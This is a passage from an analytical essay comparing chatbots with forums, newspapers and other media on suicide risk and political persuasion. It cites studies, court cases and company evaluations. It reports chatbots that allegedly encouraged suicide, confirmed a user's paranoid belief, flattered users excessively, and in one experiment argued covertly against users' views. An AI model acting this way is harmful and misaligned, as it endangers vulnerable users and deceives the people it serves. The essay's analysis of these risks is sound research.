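People can read an online forum like a static page, or they can post and get replies. Dunlop and colleagues (2011), in *Where Do Youth Learn About Suicides on the Internet*, interviewed 719 people aged 14 to 24 twice, a year apart. Suicidal thoughts increased more among those who had come across stories of suicide on discussion forums, even after accounting for how hopeless and suicidal they were at the start. The study found no such link for stories on social networking sites.

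Discussion may therefore be riskier than reading, but social networks allow replies too. Also, the interviewers asked about forums only at the end of the year, so someone who became suicidal in spring and then looked for a forum would look like someone the forum had harmed.

In *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, Sueki, Yonemoto and colleagues (2014) more clearly separated reading from talking. They surveyed 5,495 Japanese internet users twice, six weeks apart, and scored their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 26. For each type of internet use, the table shows how far above the predicted level users' final scores were, given their starting scores and circumstances.

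| Internet use in the month before the study | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told an anonymous person that they wanted to die | +0.55 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| Looked for information about methods | +0.45 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Asked an anonymous person for help with their mental health | −0.15 | −0.41 to 0.11 |

Looking up suicide methods, which is mostly reading, was associated with about the same increase as telling a stranger about wanting to die. Asking a stranger for help was associated with no increase. Based on these figures, what people went online for mattered more than whether they talked to anyone, though the survey didn't record whether anyone replied.

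The word "increase" is also misleading. The average score of the 2,813 people who had used the internet in any of these ways fell from 8.5 to 8.0, while the control group's stayed at 2.4, so the gap between the groups shrank from 6.1 points to 5.6. Unusually high scores tend to fall back towards the average, so the model used by Sueki and colleagues predicted that the gap would shrink further, to about 5.2. They report the difference of 0.38 as an overall rise. But if people who go online about suicide are always more suicidal than others, their scores will fall back only to their own higher average, and the model would show a rise even if internet use had no effect.

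Interviews give a better idea of how replies can affect people. In *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, one young person described writing online about wanting to die, getting three replies straight away and feeling a lot better. Another wrote a post defending people who die by suicide and was delighted when others shared and liked it. Both felt understood, but approval of the second person's post could reinforce suicidal thinking.

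Some replies encourage suicide. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) examined a Swedish forum where a person had announced their suicide. Nearly half of the posts before the death encouraged it. This is only one case, but it shows that people on a forum can urge a particular person on, which a newspaper report can't do. *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour in young people* found 15 articles reporting good influences of the internet, 19 reporting bad ones and 17 reporting both.

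### Messages to one person

In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the death of her 18-year-old boyfriend, who died when she was 17. She had sent him many messages urging him to end his life, though earlier she had told him to get treatment. The judge did not find that those messages caused his death, because he had made his own plans and had held back before. The judge based the conviction on a phone call on the night he died. He had become frightened and stopped, and Carter told him to continue. Nobody recorded the call, and the main evidence for it was a message she later sent to a friend. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

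A web page would not have changed when Conrad Roy became frightened, but Michelle Carter could respond to his second thoughts, and the judge found that her response caused his death.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, looked for suicidal people online, pretended to be a suicidal young woman and proposed pacts that he never meant to keep. Two of the people he wrote to died, a man in England in 2005 and an 18-year-old student in Canada in 2008. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide because they violated free speech. It kept the ban on assisting suicide, which can cover words alone if they give a particular person what that person needs to carry out the suicide. After further appeals, only his conviction over the man in England stood.

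Melchert-Dinkel told police he had made about ten pacts and believed five of the people had died. Even if he was right, some of them might have died without his involvement, because he chose people who were already considering suicide.

A chatbot has no motive like his, but it could write similar words. A model that tends to agree with its user might support a plan because the user seems committed to it, or might miss a moment of doubt that a caring person would act on.

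### Crisis lines and letters

Crisis lines use the same responsiveness to keep people alive. Researchers can't ethically turn callers away to see what happens to them, so most evaluations compare how people feel at the start and end of a call. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that callers became less suicidal during the call. Of the suicidal callers they reached again some weeks later, nearly 12 per cent said the call had stopped them from harming themselves. Some callers would probably have felt better anyway, since people tend to call at their worst moment.

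In 2013 Gould and colleagues published a stronger test, in which 17 American crisis centres trained their counsellors in suicide intervention at randomly assigned times. Researchers listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor were more likely to seem less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed by the end of the call. Every caller had a conversation, so the study shows that what the counsellor says makes a difference.

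Some of the best evidence on deaths, though, comes from contact that involved very little conversation. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom (2001) studied 843 people who had been in hospital because they were depressed or suicidal and had then refused further treatment. Staff sent about half of them, chosen at random, a short, friendly letter several times a year. In the first two years, 1.8 per cent of those sent letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5 per cent of the others. Staff asked for nothing in the letters, but they did reply to people who wrote back.

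A WHO trial in five countries, which Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues published in 2008, followed 1,867 people who had attempted suicide. Some had usual care, and the rest also had a one-hour information session and nine follow-up calls or visits. Within 18 months, 2.2 per cent of those who had only usual care had died by suicide, compared with 0.2 per cent of those who also had the session and follow-up. In 2015, Allison Milner and colleagues pooled trials of letters, calls and similar contact and found a less certain result. The odds of suicide were 42 per cent lower with contact, but the confidence interval ran from 76 per cent lower to 38 per cent higher.

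If a short letter can prevent deaths, part of the benefit must come from knowing that somebody remembers you, which doesn't depend on a clever answer to anything you said. A chatbot could send the same few lines, but people may not feel remembered by software.

### Suicidal users of ChatGPT

Many people now tell a chatbot that they are suicidal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this would be 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

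This estimate depends on software that searches for such conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that the software has to raise some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose the true share is 0.10 per cent and the software catches 90 per cent of those people. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users, the estimate will be 0.15 per cent, and 40 per cent of the people flagged will not be suicidal.

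The weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly share, which could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people came back every week, to 7.8 per cent, if they were different people each week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, either. Suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service with hundreds of millions of users will get messages from many people who have them.

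### Testing the replies

The simplest tests ask a chatbot one question at a time. Fortune (2025) describes one in which Ryan McBain and colleagues worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide and rank them by risk. The three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions and usually told the user to seek help instead. They were less consistent when a high-risk question was slightly more indirect.

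Single questions are a reasonable test of whether a chatbot gives out dangerous information, as a website can, but they don't show how it treats someone who keeps talking all evening. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how a person may disclose suicidal intent in one chat and then open another, where the model needs access to that disclosure to respond properly.

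Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. But in the long conversations for which it published a comparison of models, users were asking for instructions. A model could refuse every such request and still spend an hour agreeing with a user that nothing will ever get better. Anthropic found that its model did worse in longer test conversations than on single messages. Each company wrote its own test, so the results can't show whose model is safer.

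In automated grading of another set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI filled the test with cases that its models find hard, so the 9 per cent failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad reply each week.

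Experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When clinicians judged whether the models' replies on suicide, mental health and emotional reliance were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. The 91 per cent therefore measures how well GPT-5 follows OpenAI's idea of a good reply, which a fair number of clinicians might not share.

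### Evidence that chatbots help

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest to wait. Depression symptoms fell much further among those who used it, with an effect size (d) of about 0.85.

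This is a large effect, but Heinz and colleagues excluded people who were actively suicidal, the most relevant group here. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. Ordinary chatbot users don't have this supervision. And because the comparison group only waited, a printed workbook with the same exercises might have helped as much.

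Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, but the survey could reach only people who were alive and had kept using Replika, so it would have missed anyone the chatbot had seriously harmed.

### The lawsuits

Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google, which had hired its founders. She alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship before he died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

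In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents do not include the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The court did not rule on whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

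The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say that OpenAI can block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Its two main points, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), are that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

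A newspaper that gave a crisis line's number 100 times would be following the guidelines, but in a conversation, the repetition suggests that ChatGPT had recognised a danger 100 times and that its response wasn't working. Ending the conversation might have been no safer, for the reasons discussed under the guidelines. His earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was already at risk, but harmful messages are also most likely to affect people at risk.

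In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve similar cases, including Raine, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 by 1 December. Not all the cases involve a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among eight of the original twelve cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

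One of the newer lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father blames philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, which he says convinced the boy that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If the father is right, a rule against describing suicide methods would not have addressed the problem.

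A court has also refused to end a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the family alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The ruling allows the claims to be heard, but the family still has to prove them.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints give examples of ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. A state might win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would not settle the scientific question of causation. OpenAI replied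 that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

### Why counting cases cannot show cause

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is about the world average. Then 72,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or nearly 200 a day, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

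Many of those people will have used the chatbot in their last week, and some will have written to it about suicide. On the American figure given earlier, roughly 4 per cent of adults seriously consider suicide in a year. If all suicides came from this group, its rate would be 25 times the average. If the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate die by suicide at 20 times the average rate, or 180 per 100,000 a year, about 2,160 of them will die within a year without any effect from the chatbot. Any of their families could find conversations about suicide in the chat history and reasonably wonder whether those conversations caused the death.

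If the chatbot raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 5 per cent, there would be 3,600 more or fewer deaths a year. Tens of thousands of users would die by suicide in either case, so 33 lawsuits are about as likely if chatbots prevent deaths overall as if they cause them. The number of lawsuits depends at least as much on which families can access the user's account and find a lawyer as on the chatbot's effect.

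Research on the wider internet has the same difficulty. *Online harms?* covers all people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK over three years. It reports that about 43 a year had a suicide-related experience online, most often searching for information about methods. To know whether these experiences raised their risk, researchers would also need to know how many living young people had similar ones.

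Individual cases are still worth studying. A chat history can show that a model approved of a plan or gave information it should have withheld, and its developer should fix that whatever the effect on the national suicide rate. A court can also conclude that particular words caused a death, as the judge did in Carter's case after examining the events of one night. But we couldn't determine from any number of such verdicts whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

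### A study that could

One improvement would be to compare people who died with similar people who did not. *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) used a case–control analysis, the standard form of such comparisons, in a study of British patients who died between 2011 and 2021. For chatbots, researchers could match each person who had died with several living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, then check how each had used chatbots. However, a crisis can drive people to a chatbot, and older medical records won't show a crisis that began recently.

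Random assignment avoids this. A company could adapt the trial of two safe protocols suggested under the guidelines, randomly assigning users who show signs of suicidal intent to either a fixed message or a conversation. Both groups would get a crisis line's number and the same advice. The chatbot would then not discuss suicide further with the first group, but would keep talking with the second. The outcome would be deaths, as in contagion research. An independent body would link the accounts to death records, so that the company never learned who had died and the researchers never saw names beside chats.

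Deaths are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference, but a trial on a widely used chatbot could do much better. With 1.2 million people split evenly into two groups and the death rate assumed above, each group would have about 1,080 deaths in a year. The difference between the groups would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 46, the square root of the 2,160 total deaths. The trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 130 deaths, or 12 per cent. With only 240,000 people, perhaps because few countries have good enough death records, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 per cent or more.

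In practice the trial would be less sensitive than this. False alarms would bring in people who were never at risk, and some of those who got the fixed page would talk to another chatbot. Researchers would also have to ask for consent when people sign up, because nobody who has just said they want to die should have to read a consent form before getting an answer.

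## Whether the size or the type of risk changes

A conversation can persuade each person more than a leaflet does and still have less effect in total, because fewer people may agree to talk. Four quantities determine how much a persuader changes a population:

total effect = people reached × share who engage × effect per contact × share that lasts

Suppose a campaign posts a leaflet to 10,000 people. Half of them read it, it moves each reader by 7 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 per cent of the change lasts until polling day. The total lasting change is 10,000 × 0.5 × 7 × 0.4, or 14,000 points. The campaign could instead offer the same 10,000 people a chat that moves each participant by 10 points. If the effect lasts equally well, 35 per cent of them would have to accept for the chat to match the leaflet.

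In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than its 200-word messages. At that rate, conversations have a larger total effect than the messages only if they engage more than 71 per cent as many people (1 ÷ 1.41). For GPT-4.5, whose conversations were 52 per cent more persuasive, the threshold is 66 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both effects fade at the same rate, and some evidence supports this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Americans either chat with an AI or watch a three-minute video of a teacher. The AI and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.36 points after the chat and 0.35 after the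 video. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, a little over half their original size. On this topic at least, the last term in the formula cancels out, and the comparison depends on how many people engage.

### Getting people to talk

Few people accept an offer of political conversation from a stranger. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who talked to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) sent at least two messages.

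Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried using chatbots to text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. At that reply rate, the conversation persuades more people than a fixed text only if fewer than 2.4 per cent would have read the text.

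That slightly understates the chatbot's reach, because its first text is also a fixed message that people may read even if they never reply. A campaign can therefore use the chatbot as both a leaflet and a conversation. It may also have aims for the conversation besides persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters, and according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), they use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages.

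Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experiments don't test this step because researchers pay participants for their attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion more broadly, to include attracting attention and building relationships. Under that definition, attracting attention is a skill AI could improve at, so today's low reply rates may not last.

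Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasive AI has had no visible effect outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. Some of the five operations replied to their own posts because nobody else did, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

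This evidence shows that AI doesn't make people pay attention, but it shows little about the effects of conversation. The advertisements were static messages, and the influence operations mostly failed to find anyone to talk to. The election argument is also weak because a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed in a four-point polling error that had other causes.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

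Chen and colleagues combined reach and effect by estimating what a campaign pays for each additional supporter of its policy. Their estimates were $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. The apparent advantage of chatbots depends on one assumption.

Both formats had raised support by about 5 percentage points after about a month. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer. If it worked as well in real life as in the survey, each persuaded voter would cost 5 cents ÷ 0.05, or $1. But viewers at home are less attentive than survey participants. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, which raises the cost to $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain. Each conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, mainly to recruit people and, in some cases, pay them, so each persuaded voter would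 cost $48 to $74.

The median expert thought that advertisements would keep 14 per cent of their effect, and at that rate a persuaded voter costs about $7. Advertisements are probably the better buy, because they become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once they keep slightly more than 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion and real campaigns often achieve very little. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may lose some of its effect outside a survey.

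Advertisements are also easier to scale. The cheapest conversations came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. It had about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain roughly 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, even on the 1 per cent assumption.

### When people start the conversation themselves

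These figures apply to a campaign that has to approach strangers. Hundreds of millions of people already use a chatbot every week, and the company that runs it pays nothing extra to reach them. If the company wanted to change their politics, it might not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the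 end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion shifted support for one proposal, a payment of $1,500 a month, by 1 percentage point, which could be chance. The open conversation shifted support for it by 21 percentage points.

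The formula helps explain this tenfold gap. Only about half of the people in the hidden-persuasion group saw the argument because of their assignment, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five comes from a smaller effect on those who did see it. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and it raised the subject while the person was asking about something else. Some of the effect may also have faded, because the researchers measured opinions right after the open conversation but often weeks after a hidden argument.

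Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the argument more chances to come up, since people often discuss jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40 per cent still hadn't encountered it.

Elections may offer even fewer openings. They came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the midterms. The share of people who discuss elections must be higher, because each person has many conversations. Someone who has ten a week would have about a one in three chance of mentioning elections within eight weeks if the subject came up at random, but political subjects don't. In the trial, basic income came up between two and three times per person on average, so chance alone would have left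 only about 10 per cent of people without it. The people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

A company could argue more openly, but that might annoy its customers. Even the hidden version made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and say they were less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the trial.

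An effect of 1 percentage point would still matter if it were real. Among 50 million voters, it would amount to 500,000 people, and Velez and colleagues point out that effects this small could decide a close election. Campaign advertisements have effects of similar size, and campaigns pay each time somebody sees one.

The trial is a poor guide to subjects that users raise themselves. A person who asks whether to leave their partner, or whether life is worth living, wants a full answer, so the chatbot can address the subject immediately and at length. Lack of engagement severely limits political persuasion, but it hardly limits influence in these conversations.

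### How long the effect lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up to its debater experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, in which 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

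The researchers had not planned this follow-up, and no group read a fixed message, so the results can't show whether the effects of conversation last longer than those of text. But they show that the change in political opinion measured after a single conversation overstates the lasting change by a factor of about seven.

The fading of persuasion matters less when a decision comes soon after the conversation. If a chatbot persuades a voter the night before an election, the effect has to last only a day to influence the vote. For an irreversible decision, such as sending money to a fraudster or attempting suicide, an effect that lasts an hour may be enough.

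The formula also treats a small shift in many people as equal to a large shift in a few, which is reasonable for counting votes but not for severe harms. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that even a low success rate matters when the subject is serious crime. If a chatbot persuaded one user in a million to commit a violent attack, average opinion about violence would barely change.

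### The earlier argument about video games

So far the question has been how much harm conversation does. Conversation might also do a type of harm that no static message could, however persuasive or widely seen. The US Supreme Court considered a similar claim about interactivity in 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to people under 18. It argued that these games were a special problem because players take part in the violence and decide how it turns out. The court struck the law down seven to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called taking part in the violence "more a matter of degree than of kind". He noted that readers had been choosing their own way through adventure books since 1969, and that any good novel draws its readers into the story.

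Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law should be struck down, because he considered it too vague, but thought the majority had dismissed the difference too quickly. He compared a person reading about the axe murder in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* with a player who decides to kill a lifelike victim and acts out the blow. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that games could do more harm than books or films because they reward players for violence and so teach it.

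Research gives Breyer's view little support. Craig Anderson, a psychologist whose studies California relied on, had conceded in an earlier case that violent games had about the same effect on aggression as violent television. John Sherry pooled the studies available in 2001 and found a correlation of 0.15 between violent games and aggression, about half the figure from an earlier review of television. But the games of the 1990s were crude, and the two reviews covered different people and measures.

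Hanneke Polman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2008 by holding the content constant. Some children aged 10 to 13 played a violent game while others only watched it. Other children then reported who had been aggressive during free play at school. Boys who had played were more aggressive than boys who had watched, but girls showed no difference. The study had only 57 children in three groups, with about ten boys in each, so it is weak evidence that interactivity made the violence more harmful. The overall effect of violent games also appears to be small. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. After accounting for earlier aggression and other differences, they found an association of about 0.08 between playing violent games and later physical aggression.

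The video game precedent is a reason to be suspicious of the argument that an interactive medium must be more harmful because it feels more involving. But it doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because video games are interactive in a different way. The player's choices decide what happens next, but the game's makers wrote the possible events in advance, so a reviewer with enough time could examine most of them. Nobody can read everything a chatbot might say, because much of it depends on what its users write.

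### Nobody else sees the conversation

One argument that the type of risk changes is that conversations are private. Anyone, including rival editors and researchers, can read a newspaper's front page. Usually only the user and the company have access to a chat, and the company may never look at it.

Chatbots are unusual in reaching millions of people privately. Letters and phone calls are also private, but one person can only write or make so many, and newspapers reach millions in public. A harmful pattern in chatbot conversations could therefore go on for much longer before anyone noticed it.

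Velez and colleagues point out, however, that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. In their trial, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, so an auditor could have detected this with a few hundred ordinary questions. This method would work much less well for a fault that appears only after three weeks of conversations with one lonely person, because the auditor would have to recreate those conversations.

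Privacy may also prevent some harm. A celebrity's suicide leads to other deaths partly because many people hear about it at once, but a private conversation gives nobody else an example to follow. If journalists later report a suicide linked to such a conversation, the risk of imitation returns, and the existing guidelines for reporting on suicide apply.

Privacy mainly affects how long a problem continues and how hard it is to prove. These are good reasons to worry, but they concern the amount of harm rather than its type. A leaflet with the same content, delivered secretly to the same people, would harm them in the same way.

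### People at risk come to it and say so

A newspaper reaches people at risk along with everyone else, but a chatbot gets messages from people looking for an answer to their problem. They may tell it more than they would tell a person. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to a computer-generated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did.

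Some of this is again a matter of size. In the earlier example of a country of 30 million people, a celebrity's suicide led to 65 further deaths, all of which might have been among the 1.2 million people already at risk. If so, a chatbot that reached only those 1.2 million and had the same effect on each of them would cause the same 65 deaths with one twenty-fifth of the newspaper's audience. For severe harms, the formula should therefore count only the people at risk whom a medium reaches. Books and websites about suicide also attract people at risk, so this concentration isn't unique to conversation.

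Disclosure changes the type of risk, because a chatbot can respond badly to what a person tells it, while a static message can't respond at all. If someone tells a chatbot that they want to die and it changes the subject, they may decide that there is no point in telling anyone else. But a chatbot can also detect that a particular person is in danger and help them get through the night, which no static message can do. Disclosure therefore increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit of conversation, and it doesn't show that the overall effect is harmful.

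### The user helps to write it

An editor can remove a dangerous sentence from a newspaper report before anyone reads it. A conversation can produce a belief that neither side began with, as happened to the user who started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was one of the characters. No editor could have removed that belief in advance, because the user and the chatbot developed it together.

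Conversational AI seems to differ in type from static media because it can build on a person's belief as it develops. Friends and strangers on forums can do this too, so the difference in type doesn't extend to human conversation. With AI, though, a company can offer this sort of conversation to everyone, at any hour.

A new type of harm is not necessarily a larger one, and no experiment has yet measured how much harm a chatbot adds by following a person's beliefs as they change.

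### Responsibility towards one person

American courts have treated speech to the public differently from speech to a particular person. In 1988, a California court rejected a lawsuit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, partly because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not been urging particular listeners to act in real time. In contrast, a judge convicted Michelle Carter, who had urged a particular person to kill himself while they were on the phone.

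Legal liability doesn't depend entirely on interactivity, though. In 1975, California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a death during a contest that offered prizes to the first listeners to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to catch up with him had forced another driver off the road. The broadcast was one-way, but the station was urging listeners on as events unfolded, and the danger was easy to foresee.

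A chatbot fits these cases awkwardly. It responds to one person at a particular moment, as Carter did, but nobody at the company chose the words or knew the user existed. The lawsuits against chatbot companies therefore rely heavily on product liability, which treats a harmful reply as a defect in a product the company supplies to the public.

Responsibility concerns who must answer for a harm and what they should have done to prevent it. A death is equally bad whether it follows a song or a chat, but it is fair to expect more of a company that has been told a particular user is in danger than of a musician who will never meet his listeners.

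### One model, millions of conversations

There is a good argument that chatbots are still a mass medium. Although each conversation is different, the same few models write one side of them all, so a change to one model can affect millions of people at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A month earlier, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering.

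On this view, whoever controls the model holds the power, as newspaper owners once did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They could do this even if everyone had equal access to the models.

Shared faults also change the pattern of harm. Suppose that 10,000 human advisers each talk to 100 people a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving dangerous advice that year. About 100 advisers will do so, affecting 10,000 people. Now suppose that one model talks to the same million people and has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing the same fault. The average harm is the same, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody gets dangerous advice, and in the other year a million people do. But the company can correct the model for everyone at once, which is much easier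 than finding and retraining 100 advisers.

A faulty chatbot is like mass media in that the same fault reaches many people, but the content differs for each user. Millions of people can read the same newspaper article and compare what they read. Chatbot users each see a different conversation, so each may take the fault for a response to something they said. Grok's fault was easy to spot because it was unrelated to the conversation about baseball in which it appeared. Excessive agreement is harder to spot because it always fits the subject.

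The best argument for treating AI as something new is that a chatbot can make the same mistake in a million conversations while tailoring its reply to each person. A newspaper also repeats its mistakes to every reader, but in the same words, while human advisers tailor their replies but don't all make the same mistakes.

Shared faults should in principle be easier to study than separate ones, because an update has a date, as a newspaper report does, but their effects could still be hard to detect in monthly suicide counts. The US had about 3,600 suicides in a normal month around the time of Robin Williams's death. If a third of those people had used the same chatbot, and a faulty update had raised its users' suicide rate by 5 per cent, there would have been 60 more deaths that month, which is about as much as monthly counts of that size vary by chance.

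## How to test a model's power to persuade

In the cheapest test of persuasion, a developer has its model write arguments, and human raters or a second model score how persuasive each one seems. This is quick enough to compare thousands of messages, but it doesn't measure whether the arguments change anyone's mind. It also can't detect anything a model gains by answering objections, because the test doesn't include a conversation.

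The scores may not track real persuasion either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that changed their view. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Adding more models to the panel wouldn't help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people.

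People might struggle too if asked to guess what changed a stranger's mind, so the test was hard. But it was easier than predicting the result of a conversation, because Chen and colleagues left out replies that succeeded only after further discussion.

### Models persuading models

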